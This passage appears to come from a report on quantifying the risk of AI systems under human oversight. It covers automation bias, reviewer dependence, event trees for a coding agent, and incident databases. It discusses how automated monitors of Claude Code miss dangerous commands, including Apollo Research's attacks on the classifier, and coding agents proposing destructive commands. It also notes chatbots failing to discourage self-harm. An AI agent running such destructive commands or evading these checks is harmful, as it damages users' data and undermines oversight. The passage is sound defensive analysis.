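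That 14.3% was also the lowest miss rate the readers could have achieved with the software, if they had acted on every correct mark and still recalled all the cancers they had found unaided. They missed 24.2% with it and 24.7% without it. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) notes that many other studies have found no significant improvement in accuracy from such software.

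The software affected decisions, but the effects largely cancelled out. When it correctly marked a cancer, 147 decisions changed from wrong to right and 113 from right to wrong. When it missed the cancer, 73 decisions improved and 89 got worse. People sometimes change their minds on a second reading anyway, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference between the marked and missed cancers.

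A follow-up suggested that readers were relying on the absence of marks. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, assembled 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's output and 19 others saw them without it. Among the cancers with no marks at all, excluding six that were probably invisible on the images, readers with the software recalled 33% and readers without it recalled 54%. The software usually put several false marks on an image, so an unmarked one was reasonable evidence that the patient was healthy. Relying on that evidence helped readers with normal cases but made them worse at catching difficult cancers. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the groups at random, though, and the software missed far more of these cancers than it had in the trial.

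The effect may also depend on the reader's skill. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial, ranking readers by the share of cancers they recalled minus the share of healthy patients they recalled. With the software, the 44 lower-ranked readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones. Those six found about 40% of the difficult cancers unaided, but the software correctly marked only four of the 15, so deferring to it could lower their detection rate.

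The result for the best readers is tentative. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. The six best readers were also ranked by their unaided scores, so some of their lead may have been luck that would have disappeared on any second reading. The researchers doubt that luck explains the decline, but a new trial would be a better test. An operator can still compare its best reviewers' results with and without the system, because an average across all reviewers could hide a decline among the best.

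*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. Those experiments predate current models, so the averages are now mainly of historical interest. But in the 2026 heart-sound study, doctors likewise did worse than the AI alone in the block where the AI was most accurate.

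### THERP's levels of dependence

When nobody has measured how often two reviewers miss the same cases, an analyst can use a rule from human reliability analysis. THERP, the nuclear industry's handbook method, has five levels of dependence, and *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formula for each. In the formulas, k is the second reviewer's miss rate if the two reviewers are independent.

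| Dependence | Second miss rate after a first miss | Joint miss rate if each reviewer misses 20% | Joint miss rate if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 4% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 4.8% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 6.3% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 12% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 20% | 1% |

If a first reviewer misses 20% of 1,000 errors, 200 remain. An independent second reviewer with the same miss rate catches 160 of those, but a highly dependent one catches only 80. Wrongly assuming independence underestimates the joint miss rate by the largest factor when both reviewers are good. If each misses 1% of errors, high dependence makes the joint miss rate about 50 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their individual rates.

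Yang and Park point out that THERP's levels never had a documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park's proposed replacement estimates dependence from counts of failures. It simplifies to:

degree of dependence = 1 − (second check's catch rate among the first check's misses ÷ its overall catch rate)

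THERP's low, moderate and high levels correspond to 5%, 14% and 50%. Applying the formula to the counts above gives 43% for unaided mammogram readers as a check on the software, and 62% for people as a check on Anthropic's classifier. The second estimate relies on a count of only 6, so anything from about 20% to 80% is plausible. Both central estimates are well above the moderate level.

The degree of dependence changes with the order of the checks. If people go first in the Claude Code example, the automated check catches 87.9% of what they miss, compared with 89.0% overall, and the degree of dependence is only about 1%. People missed so many commands that a miss by them is weak evidence of how difficult a command was. The joint miss rate is 10.4% in either order, but an analyst who uses the degree of dependence from one order for the reverse order will get the wrong answer.

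Yang and Park tried their method on student operators in a nuclear simulator. The degree of dependence ranged from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions, but each estimate is based on only one or two students who failed both actions. They describe the work as preliminary.

Asking why the first reviewer would miss the error helps an analyst choose a level of dependence without data. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) argues that dependence between larger tasks comes from a mistaken understanding that persists from one task to the next. If a reviewer recognises a wrong dose but clicks "approve" by accident, a colleague is no more likely than usual to miss it, which suggests zero dependence. If the reviewer instead believes a plausible but false explanation for the dose, a colleague who reads the same explanation may well believe it too, which suggests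 a high level.

Whaley and Kelly also warn against counting one cause twice. An analyst who has already raised both reviewers' miss rates because the reviewers are short of time shouldn't add dependence for the same reason. NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, drops the fixed levels of dependence. Analysts instead identify how the first failure changes the conditions for the second task, then recalculate the probability of an error on that task under those conditions.

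### Two reviewers and one flag

The British visa-test case from the first section shows that a second reviewer can add little. Software flagged 97% of recordings as possibly involving a stand-in. Two ETS staff had to agree before a result became invalid, but staff still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests.

A wrongful flag led to an invalid result only if both reviewers accepted it, but this safeguard is much weaker if seeing the flag biases them both. Suppose each reviewer, hearing a recording with no flag, would wrongly suspect an honest candidate 20% of the time. Two independent reviewers would then both be wrong about 4% of honest candidates. Now suppose that seeing the flag before listening raises each reviewer's rate to 80%. Even if they never speak to each other, both will be wrong about 64% of the honest candidates whose tests the software flagged.

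These rates are invented, but Hoffmann thinks automation bias and anchoring probably influenced the reviewers. In anchoring, people start from a machine's answer and don't move far from it. If the reviewers lacked the skill to compare voices themselves, they would have had little except the flag to base their decisions on.

The flag also provided almost no evidence of cheating. When software flags 97% of recordings, a flag can raise the probability of cheating by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. If 20% of candidates had cheated, the probability for a flagged candidate would be no higher than 20.6%. All the invalidations could be correct only if nearly half of all candidates, or more, had used a stand-in. Two people agreeing with the same flag was weak support for such an extraordinary finding.

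### Ways to reduce dependence

Giving the second reviewer different information has the best theoretical support. Whaley and Kelly argue that new information corrects a shared mistake more reliably than a different crew or a longer delay, because colleagues can share the same assumptions for months. They base this on psychological research into memory and decision-making and didn't test it on pairs of reviewers. There is some evidence that more information improves a single check. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's automated check, Anthropic gave the check more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The test didn't measure whether people would miss the same attacks that the check still missed.

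An operator can also hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has recorded a decision. ETS could have mixed flagged and unflagged recordings without labels, which would have kept the flag from influencing reviewers and shown how often they suspected unflagged candidates. Instructions alone are a poor substitute. The mammogram trial told readers to examine the films before looking at the software's marks, but observers still saw readers use the marks to decide whom to recall. If reviewers can change their recorded decisions later, as doctors did in the heart-sound experiment, the operator should keep the original answers.

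Software can be designed to catch what people miss. Alberdi and colleagues (2005) suggest making detection software more sensitive to the kinds of cancer that readers often miss, even if its average accuracy doesn't improve. The illustrative model supports this, since improving the software on difficult cancers prevented about eight times as many misses as improving it on easy ones. Alberdi and colleagues did not test the idea, and extra sensitivity could produce more false marks for readers to dismiss.

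Physically separating the two tasks may also help. In Yang and Park's preliminary analysis, the degree of dependence was 26 percentage points lower when operators carried out two actions in different parts of the display. The same analysis found more dependence when the two actions needed different kinds of thinking, possibly because they were consecutive steps of one task. So making two checks different in some way may not make them more independent.

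Explanations and training have mixed results. Hoffmann cites research in which explanations of an AI system's output sometimes made cognitive biases worse. People who knew less about AI relied on it more, but those who knew more could distrust it so much that their decisions became less accurate. Reading the same persuasive explanation could also give both reviewers the same mistaken belief.

Planted errors can remind reviewers that the first check misses some errors, and can measure how often the second check misses the same ones. The 2005 City University paper recommends occasionally adding fictitious cases with wrong software output to readers' normal work, but reports no trial of this. To measure the overlap, the planted errors should be ones that the first check has already missed. If that check misses 10% of errors, only about 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen errors will get past it and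 test the second check. An operator that has saved 100 such misses can get the same information by planting only those.

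## Combining the inputs in a worked estimate

An analyst has to combine how often a system fails, how many outputs people check and how many errors they catch into one estimate. The crudest way is to multiply the estimated technical risk by a score for the people and organisation around the system. An event tree follows each failure through the checks in order and multiplies the probabilities along each branch. A Bayesian network links conditional probabilities, so it can include a condition, such as a deadline, that changes several of them at once.

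| Method | What the analyst needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on total risk | A technical estimate and a score for the surroundings | Roughly ranking many systems before anyone has measured a catch rate |
| Event tree | A probability for each step, given the steps before it | Checks that happen in a known order, at least some of them measured |
| Bayesian network | A probability for each combination of conditions | One cause affects several steps, or new evidence keeps arriving |

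### Hendrycks's formula

A well-known formula of the multiplying kind comes from Dan Hendrycks's 2024 textbook on AI safety. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, write it as:

risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

Here h stands for each hazardous event, and the analyst adds up the results for all of them. Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) explains an earlier version using the example of a chemical plant that might leak. Using less dangerous chemicals reduces the hazard, building the plant far from towns reduces exposure, and giving workers protective clothing reduces vulnerability. The paper also divides the risk by people's ability to cope with or recover from an accident.

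Human oversight fits into these terms fairly easily. A reviewer who catches errors makes the organisation less vulnerable to them, and a manager who can shut the system down quickly improves the organisation's ability to cope. But Hendrycks and Mazeika say the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so their version is closer to a checklist than a calculation, and doubling vulnerability needn't double the risk.

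An analyst can turn the formula into a calculation by defining vulnerability as the share of failures that get past every check. P(h) must then be the probability of a failure before any checks are applied. Records of actual harm already reflect the checks, so an analyst who takes P(h) from those records counts the checks twice.

### The socio-technical alignment variable

Flehmig and colleagues, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, think Hendrycks's formula still leaves out how well an AI system, its operators and their organisation work together. They propose multiplying Kaplan and Garrick's table of scenarios by a new variable, socio-technical alignment (STA):

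R = STA × {(sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ)}

The letters in brackets are each scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. STA can take any value above 0 and up to 2. A value below 1 means that people and technology work well together and reduce the risk, 1 leaves it unchanged, and a value above 1 increases it. The variable has three parts:

- Technical alignment includes whether the system or its developers explain what it does and where its limits are.
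- Human alignment covers operators' competence, their relevant knowledge and how far they trust the system.
- Organisational alignment covers safety culture and the quality of training.

All three have to be good for STA to fall below 1, but Flehmig and colleagues give no formula for combining them.

Flehmig and colleagues' case study is about refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen, known as bunkering. If hydrogen leaks, an AI system predicts whether, 200 seconds later, the air will contain enough of it to burn. The warning gives operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The study compares a basic design with one that adds software to monitor the AI and check its input data. The usual equation suggests that the additions reduce risk, because the AI misses fewer leaks. But they also give operators a more complicated system to understand, and the monitor's output may conflict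 with the AI's prediction or with the operators' own judgement. Without better training and procedures, the design with the added software could be more dangerous than the basic one.

This is a good point, but an ordinary event tree can represent it without a new variable. Suppose 1,000 leaks would reach the flammable level if nobody acted. In the basic design, the AI predicts 90% of them and operators deal with 80% of those it predicts, which leaves 280 for the automatic shutdown. If the shutdown fails 1% of the time, there are 2.8 accidents. Now suppose the extra software lets the AI predict 95% of leaks, but confused operators deal with only 70% of those. The shutdown then handles 335 leaks, and accidents rise to about 3.4. The new design is safer only if operators deal with at least 76% of predicted leaks. These numbers are invented, since the case study contains none and never calculates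 a value for STA.

The example also shows how STA could lead to double counting. Flehmig and colleagues draw an event tree for the leak and say that operators' training and the clarity of the monitoring affect the probabilities on its branches. An analyst who adjusts those probabilities for these factors and then multiplies the result by STA counts their effects twice. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the traditional equation can already contain these factors, but argue that analysts tend to neglect them when no variable represents them.

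The upper limit of 2 is harder to defend. In the coding example below, poor oversight makes severe harm nine times as frequent, but STA could at most double the estimate. STA has no similar lower limit, so an analyst could enter 0.01 for a well-run organisation and reduce its estimated risk a hundredfold. STA also applies equally to every scenario, even though operators' training matters much more in some than in others.

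Flehmig and colleagues accept that their case study doesn't validate the variable, and leave measuring its three parts to future work. Until then, the parts make a reasonable list of questions to ask about an organisation. An operator with 50 systems and no catch rates could use them to decide which systems to examine first, but it shouldn't report the resulting scores as risks.

### An event tree for a coding agent

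Suppose a firm's coding agent proposes 50 dangerous commands a month, and 10% of those that run cause severe harm, such as destroying customers' data. The firm requires developers to review every command, and its managers believe the developers catch 90% of the dangerous ones. If they are right, five dangerous commands run each month, causing an average of 0.5 severe harms, or one every two months.

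Now suppose a quarter of the commands skip review because developers have bypassed the prompts, and reviewers catch only 13.6% of the rest. The tree has three branches.

| What happens to the command | Calculation | Commands a month |
|---|---|---|
| It skips review and runs | 50 × 0.25 | 12.5 |
| A developer reviews it, misses the danger and lets it run | 50 × 0.75 × 0.864 | 32.4 |
| A developer reviews it and stops it | 50 × 0.75 × 0.136 | 5.1 |

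In total, 44.9 dangerous commands run and cause about 4.5 severe harms a month. The managers underestimated the harm by a factor of nine, even though the model is the same in both cases.

The firm could also use an automated check, alone or with a person reviewing everything it lets through.

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands that run | Severe harms a month |
|---|---|---|
| People review every command and catch 90% | 5.0 | 0.5 |
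| 25% skip review, and people catch 13.6% of the rest | 44.9 | 4.5 |
| Automated check alone | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| Automated check, then a human reviewer | 5.2 | 0.52 |

The 50 commands, the 10% and the managers' 90% are invented. The other inputs come from Anthropic's data on Claude Code, described earlier: the quarter of sessions that began with prompts bypassed, the testers' 13.6% catch rate, the automated check's 11.0% miss rate, and the 10.4% of commands that both missed. Using them requires assuming that this firm's dangerous commands resemble those in Anthropic's test and are equally common in sessions with and without prompts. The tree also leaves out the harm done when a check wrongly blocks safe commands.

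Tests of the model could supply only part of this estimate. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) describes an assessment for organisations that buy a finished model. It lists measures of accuracy, fairness, privacy, resistance to attack and explainability that require only the model and its data. Such tests could help the firm estimate how often its agent proposes a dangerous command, but they wouldn't show that developers had turned the prompts off.

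### Why the order of the branches matters

Each probability in an event tree should apply to the cases that reach that branch. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, conditions every factor in its formula on the events before it. In the coding example, the 10% should therefore be the rate of severe harm among dangerous commands that get past the checks, which may differ from the rate among all dangerous commands.

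Suppose half of the 50 commands are blatant and half are subtle, and the automated check misses 2% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Its overall miss rate is still 11%. If 18% of the blatant commands and 2% of the subtle ones would cause severe harm, the average is still 10%, but the check misses only 0.19 severely harmful commands a month. If instead 2% of the blatant commands and 18% of the subtle ones would cause severe harm, it misses 0.91. An analyst who multiplied the averages would report 0.55 in both cases.

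The tree also shows that the value of one improvement can depend on another. Suppose the firm stops developers from bypassing review.

| Reviewers' catch rate | Severe harms with 25% bypassing | Severe harms with no bypassing |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Ending the bypass prevents only about 4% of the harm if reviewers catch little, but more than two-thirds if they are good. A single multiplier for "quality of oversight" would hide this difference, and the firm might spend months enforcing a review that hardly works. It would do better to improve the review first, or at least while enforcing it.

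### When several inputs share a cause

The tree uses the same 25% bypass rate for the whole month, but developers may bypass review mainly when they are busiest. Suppose a quarter of sessions take place in the rush before a product release and produce half of the 50 dangerous commands. Developers bypass review in 55% of the rushed sessions and 15% of the others, so the average is still 25%. Even if reviewers always catch 90% of the dangerous commands they see, the firm has about 2.1 severe harms a month instead of the 1.6 in the table.

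A Bayesian network, like Wen's for chemical plants, represents the release as a separate condition, with arrows to the number of dangerous commands and the bypass rate. With only one shared cause, drawing one tree for rushed sessions and another for the rest is easier and also gives 2.1.

The network is more useful for reasoning backwards from an observation. If a severe harm has just occurred, the probability that it came from a rushed session is about 72%, although only a quarter of sessions are rushed. The firm would therefore have good reason to investigate its releases first. It can also enter new evidence into the network, such as a poor result in a seeded test, and update every estimate that depends on it. *CENTRY* (2026) similarly proposes a probabilistic model for updating risk estimates over time, and notes that the same AI system can carry different risks for different users.

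The disadvantage of a Bayesian network is the number of probabilities it needs. If the bypass rate depends on five yes-or-no conditions, the analyst needs a figure for each of 32 combinations and will probably have to guess most of them. An event tree with three measured inputs is usually more trustworthy than a network that relies mostly on guesses.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment is the general name for methods that trace how accidents could happen and estimate the probability of each sequence. Engineers have used it for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapt it to general-purpose AI systems, with a workbook that guides assessors through four main steps:

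1. They go through the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its access to tools and other resources, and the parts of society it could affect, looking for ways each could lead to harm.
2. They write a scenario for each serious possibility and break it into steps.
3. They estimate the severity of the outcome on a six-level scale and its likelihood on a nine-level scale.
4. The workbook converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9 and reports the highest for each group of characteristics, so that an average can't hide the worst scenario.

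For a simple case of misuse, the likelihood is:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

A risk can spread through careless use, or because outsiders cannot see how people are using a system and so cannot oversee it properly. Assessors can use the failure rate of human oversight as evidence when estimating a step's likelihood. The simple formula has no separate term for an overseer, but an analyst can add one by splitting the last step into the probability that the checks miss the misuse and the probability of harm once they have missed it.

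Wisakanto and colleagues also treat the assessors as a source of error. They want assessors whose incentives don't depend on the result, because bad incentives could systematically distort it. Team members first make independent estimates, then compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely. The team keeps the highest estimate that survives this discussion, to guard against underestimating the risk. This is sensible when an underestimate could lead to catastrophe, but it makes the results unsuitable for calculating an average loss.

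Each main likelihood level covers about a tenfold range. Wisakanto and colleagues chose such wide bands because nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event precisely. These bands work less well for frequent harms. In the coding example, at least one severe harm a year is almost certain whether the monthly average is 0.5 or 4.5, so both arrangements would get the highest likelihood level. Assessors could still record the difference under severity by adding up a year's harm, but the event tree shows it directly.

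Wisakanto and colleagues described an early version of the workbook, and their evidence for it was feedback from risk experts. They didn't compare its estimates with later events, which would be very difficult for the rare catastrophes that most concern them.

### Replacing single values with ranges

An estimate of 4.5 severe harms a month looks more certain than its inputs. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same criticism of safety tests for AI models, which typically report a single figure with no interval around it. An analyst can avoid this in four steps:

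1. Give each input a range that is 90% likely to contain the true value, and decide how the probability is spread within and beyond it.
2. Run a Monte Carlo simulation, as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks, with about 10,000 draws. Inputs that tend to move together should also move together in the draws.
3. Sort the results. The middle one is the median, and the middle 90% give the range to report.
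4. Vary one input at a time across its range, keeping the others at their central values, to see which changes the result most.

The table shows the last step for the firm whose developers bypass review. The 5% to 30% range for the catch rate comes from the section on measuring overseers, and the other ranges are invented.

| Input | Central value | Range | Severe harms a month across the range |
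|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands a month | 50 | 25 to 100 | 2.2 to 9.0 |
| Share that cause severe harm if they run | 10% | 2.5% to 40% | 1.1 to 18 |
| Share that skip review | 25% | 15% to 40% | 4.4 to 4.6 |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 5% to 30% | 4.8 to 3.9 |

The estimate is about 0.5 severe harms a month if every input takes its best value and 39 if every input takes its worst, but both cases are unlikely. If the inputs vary independently and follow lognormal distributions, in which halving a value is as likely as doubling it, the 90% range for the total is about 1 to 21 a month.

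The median is still about 4.5 severe harms a month, but the average is about 7. The average is higher because the firm has about 13 more severe harms a month if the share of severe commands is four times the analyst's estimate, but only about three fewer if it is a quarter of it. A firm that budgets for losses using the central value of each input would therefore set aside too little on average.

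The share of commands that cause severe harm accounts for about 80% of the uncertainty (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale), and the two human inputs account for less than 1%. The human inputs add little uncertainty because everyone agrees that this firm's reviewers catch few errors. Oversight still matters, because replacing the reviewers with the automated check would prevent nearly 90% of the harm. An analyst can use this kind of sensitivity analysis to decide which input to measure better, but not to decide which one the firm should try to change.

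Which inputs the firm needs to measure also depends on the decision. If it is choosing between its current reviewers and the automated check, it can ignore the two most uncertain inputs, because they affect both options equally. Whatever their values, the current arrangement results in about eight times as much harm as the automated check.

But suppose the firm already has the automated check and is considering adding a human reviewer for $5,000 a month. In the tree, the reviewer prevents about 0.028 severe harms a month, or one every three years. The reviewer is therefore worth adding only if a severe harm costs the firm more than about $175,000. If 40% of the commands that run cause severe harm, the threshold falls to about $44,000, and if only 2.5% do, it rises to about $700,000. The firm now has good reason to measure that share, for example by running past dangerous commands in a copy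 of its systems and recording what they would have destroyed. It should also widen the range for the reviewer's estimated benefit, which is based on only six commands in Anthropic's test.

### When one incident leads to another

The tree treats every dangerous command as a separate event, but an agent that has made one mistake may build on it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) claims that doubling the number of steps before review more than doubles the chance of a harmful action when the risk at each step is small. This can't be true if the risk per step is constant. At 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one harmful action is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200, slightly less than double. The claim would hold if the risk grew as the agent went on, as it could if early mistakes led to later ones.

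Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, looked for this pattern in the logs of real coding agents. They used a Hawkes process, a model in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. The model predicted the timing of 52 incidents in 78 new sessions better than a similar one that ignored past incidents. A second dataset, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions, gave much the same result. The analysis was exploratory and the labels were provisional. Better prediction doesn't prove that one error caused the next, since a difficult task could produce several errors by itself.

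If incidents cause one another, good checks prevent more harm than the event tree suggests. Suppose the coding agent starts with 50 dangerous commands a month, but each one that runs leads to 0.3 more on average, and those can lead to others. With no bypassing and a catch rate of 13.6%, severe harms rise from 4.3 a month to 5.8. With a catch rate of 90%, they rise only from 0.50 to 0.52, because the checks stop most commands before they can cause another.

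Yan and colleagues also let supervision change over time. In their simulation, control passes between a person and the AI, and the person chooses how carefully to check. A supervisor might take over after a burst of errors and hand control back after a quiet period. When control started with the AI, the best policy their program learned had the person in charge 0.9% of the time if incidents rarely triggered others, and 73.6% of the time if that effect was three times as strong. Raising the fixed cost of human control by two-thirds reduced the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%.

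These percentages describe an invented project, so an analyst shouldn't use them in an estimate. The model also assumes that the supervisor learns about incidents as soon as they happen. This is a serious limitation because overseers often missed errors in the experiments described earlier. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays in detection could let incidents accumulate before anyone takes over. A firm that wants to adjust supervision in this way needs a way to detect errors that doesn't depend on the supervisor.

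### Whether the probabilities mislead

Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method described in the section on mapping, objects to probabilistic risk assessment itself. She argues that accidents in complex systems often arise from interactions between parts that each work as intended, which a chain of failure probabilities leaves out. Multiplying the probabilities can also make a disaster look almost impossible when a single management decision has weakened several safeguards at once. A low final estimate may then reassure managers who should be redesigning the system.

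Several cases in this report support her. ShotSpotter tied up Chicago's police even when its detector made no mistakes. Uber put one person in each test car, which weakened the human check and let the company run more cars. In the coding example, the managers' estimate of 0.5 severe harms was precise and easy to calculate, but it was far too low, mainly because they believed developers caught 90% of dangerous commands when developers caught only 13.6%. The managers also left out the branch for commands that skip review. A simulation would have corrected neither mistake, because it uses only the ranges and branches that an analyst gives it.

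The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a severe harm costs the firm $1 million, and it refuses to pay $5,000 a month for the extra reviewer. If the firm wants to minimise costs, it has acted as if the reviewer would prevent less than one severe harm every 200 months. The estimate above was one every 35 months. Writing the number down lets someone notice the difference. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly argue that rough estimates with documented reasons are a better basis for decisions than calling a catastrophe "plausible" or relying on unexamined intuition.

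This reply is right about choices between imperfect arrangements, where the firm has to compare harms. But it justifies less precision than its supporters sometimes claim. Refusing to hire the reviewer only implies that the probability is below a threshold, so the firm needs to know which side of the threshold the probability is on and doesn't need a precise estimate. The reply also doesn't help with scenarios nobody has thought of, because a firm can't form even a rough probability for a particular interaction it has never imagined.

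Leveson's objection is therefore strongest against an analyst who starts with a formula and fills in the numbers. STPA is better at finding ways that people, software and rules could combine to cause harm, including when nothing breaks. Once the analyst has found them, probabilities are better for deciding which to fix first. If an interaction is too poorly understood for even a rough range, the analyst can list it beside the estimate and say what the firm would have to change to prevent it.

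## Checking the estimate against incidents and field data

Before launch, the analyst should write down how many harms and near misses the estimate implies over a given period, and which counts would lead them to reject it. Otherwise, events after launch can't show that the estimate was wrong.

The firm with the coding agent in the previous section has two rival estimates, the managers' optimistic one and the event tree's.

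| Expected monthly count | Managers' estimate | Event tree |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands that developers stop | 45 | 5.1 |
| Dangerous commands that run without severe harm | 4.5 | 40.4 |
| Severe harms | 0.5 | 4.5 |

If severe harms occur independently, the chance of three or more in a month is about 1% under the managers' estimate and 83% under the tree's. The firm could therefore agree in advance to reject the managers' estimate if three occur in the first month. If one incident tends to set off others, the firm should require a higher count or a longer period.

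Near misses are more common than harms, so they provide evidence about the estimate sooner. If developers stop only five dangerous commands in the first month, the managers' estimate is probably wrong, even if no customer has lost any data. Either the agent proposes far fewer dangerous commands than the managers thought, or developers miss most of them. To find out which, someone has to review a random sample of the commands that developers approved.

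The analyst should also state what share of harms the firm expects to discover. If the firm would notice only half of its severe harms, the tree's estimate implies 2.25 recorded harms a month. Without that correction, a firm with poor records would look safer than it is.

### What zero incidents can show

A system that has had no incidents may still be unsafe. If no harmful event occurs in n independent uses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

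Suppose a clinic sends 1,500 letters drafted by a model and none harms a patient. The rate of harmful letters could still be as high as 3/1,500, or 0.2%, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. If the clinic sends 60,000 letters a year, as many as 120 could be harmful at that rate. To support a claim that fewer than one letter in 10,000 is harmful, the clinic would need about 30,000 letters without an incident. A single incident in n letters raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

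The rule assumes that the clinic would have noticed any harm. If the clinic would learn of only one in five harmful letters, the limit is five times as high, or 1%. The rule also assumes that later letters will resemble the first 1,500, which is doubtful if the clinic began with its simplest cases.

### What incident databases can supply

Databases of AI incidents can help an operator with little experience of its own find scenarios that its estimate has left out. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 past incidents by features such as the technology, the setting and the type of user, and suggests which failures could recur. A language model rated its suggestions above those of a generic method in 86.2% of comparisons. This is modest evidence, because a language model also supplied the relevance scores used to train the tool. Even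 a perfect match would show only that a failure is possible, and the analyst would still have to estimate how often it happens.

The databases can't supply that frequency because they don't count uses, and their contents depend on what journalists and editors look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, which brought its numbering to 1,618. These include a cluster from Kosovo, because reports of faked election videos there led Atherton to search older local coverage. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. The database also covers only a fraction of some common failures. Charlotin's collection of court decisions about invented content had 2,184 entries by October 2026, more than the AI Incident Database had in August for all kinds of harm combined.

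A larger database doesn't necessarily solve this. The OECD runs a news-based monitor that listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026. But Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the monitor contained many more duplicates than the AI Incident Database, as well as general stories that describe no single event.

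Self-driving cars are a rare case where press-based incident counts can be compared with a fuller record. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and to declare the miles they drive. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which draws on press reports, for January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays in press coverage raised it to only 0.20. Some of the mismatch may arise because the database also covers crashes outside California. Even so, an analyst using press reports to judge whether testing had become more dangerous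 in a given month would have done little better than guessing.

The mileage figures matter as much as the collision reports. From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall, although that decline could be due to chance.

Mengesha and colleagues give an example in which the number of reported incidents rose while the estimated rate of harm fell. They asked how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when American users seek support. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and web traffic data, the researchers estimated that such failures rose from 2.4 million conversations to 4 million. But the number of conversations in which users sought this support rose from about 4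 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. The researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and their simulation put the probability that use was growing while harm per use was falling at only 59%.

Incident reports are least useful for estimating the parts of a risk that depend on human behavior. A news story may report that a reviewer approved a wrong decision, but it rarely includes what was on the screen, how long the reviewer had or how many similar cases they had seen that day. Hoffmann notes that outsiders generally can't see how developers and operators made their decisions. Even the severity of an incident can be unclear. When two expert reviewers rated the harm in ten incidents for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), their agreement score was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.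 MIT says incomplete reporting is one likely reason.

The companies involved often have the missing details, but they also have a strong reason to keep them private, since a candid record of what went wrong can become evidence in a lawsuit (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. That could make products safer, but it wouldn't help an outside analyst.

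Mandatory reporting has so far done little to fill the gap. Mengesha and colleagues found that by May 2026, only the European Union and California required reports of AI incidents in general, with New York to follow in 2027. The California and New York laws cover only a handful of leading developers and the gravest events, such as catastrophic harm or loss of control, and neither requires the reports to be published. The EU's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems is broader, but the rules for those systems now apply only from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU law also doesn't require authorities to pool the reports or publish them, so analysts may still be unable to calculate an incident rate from them.

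### Flagged sessions in Claude Code

Anthropic has published a comparison from ordinary use that is directly relevant to the coding example. The company examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from account holders who had agreed to let it use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

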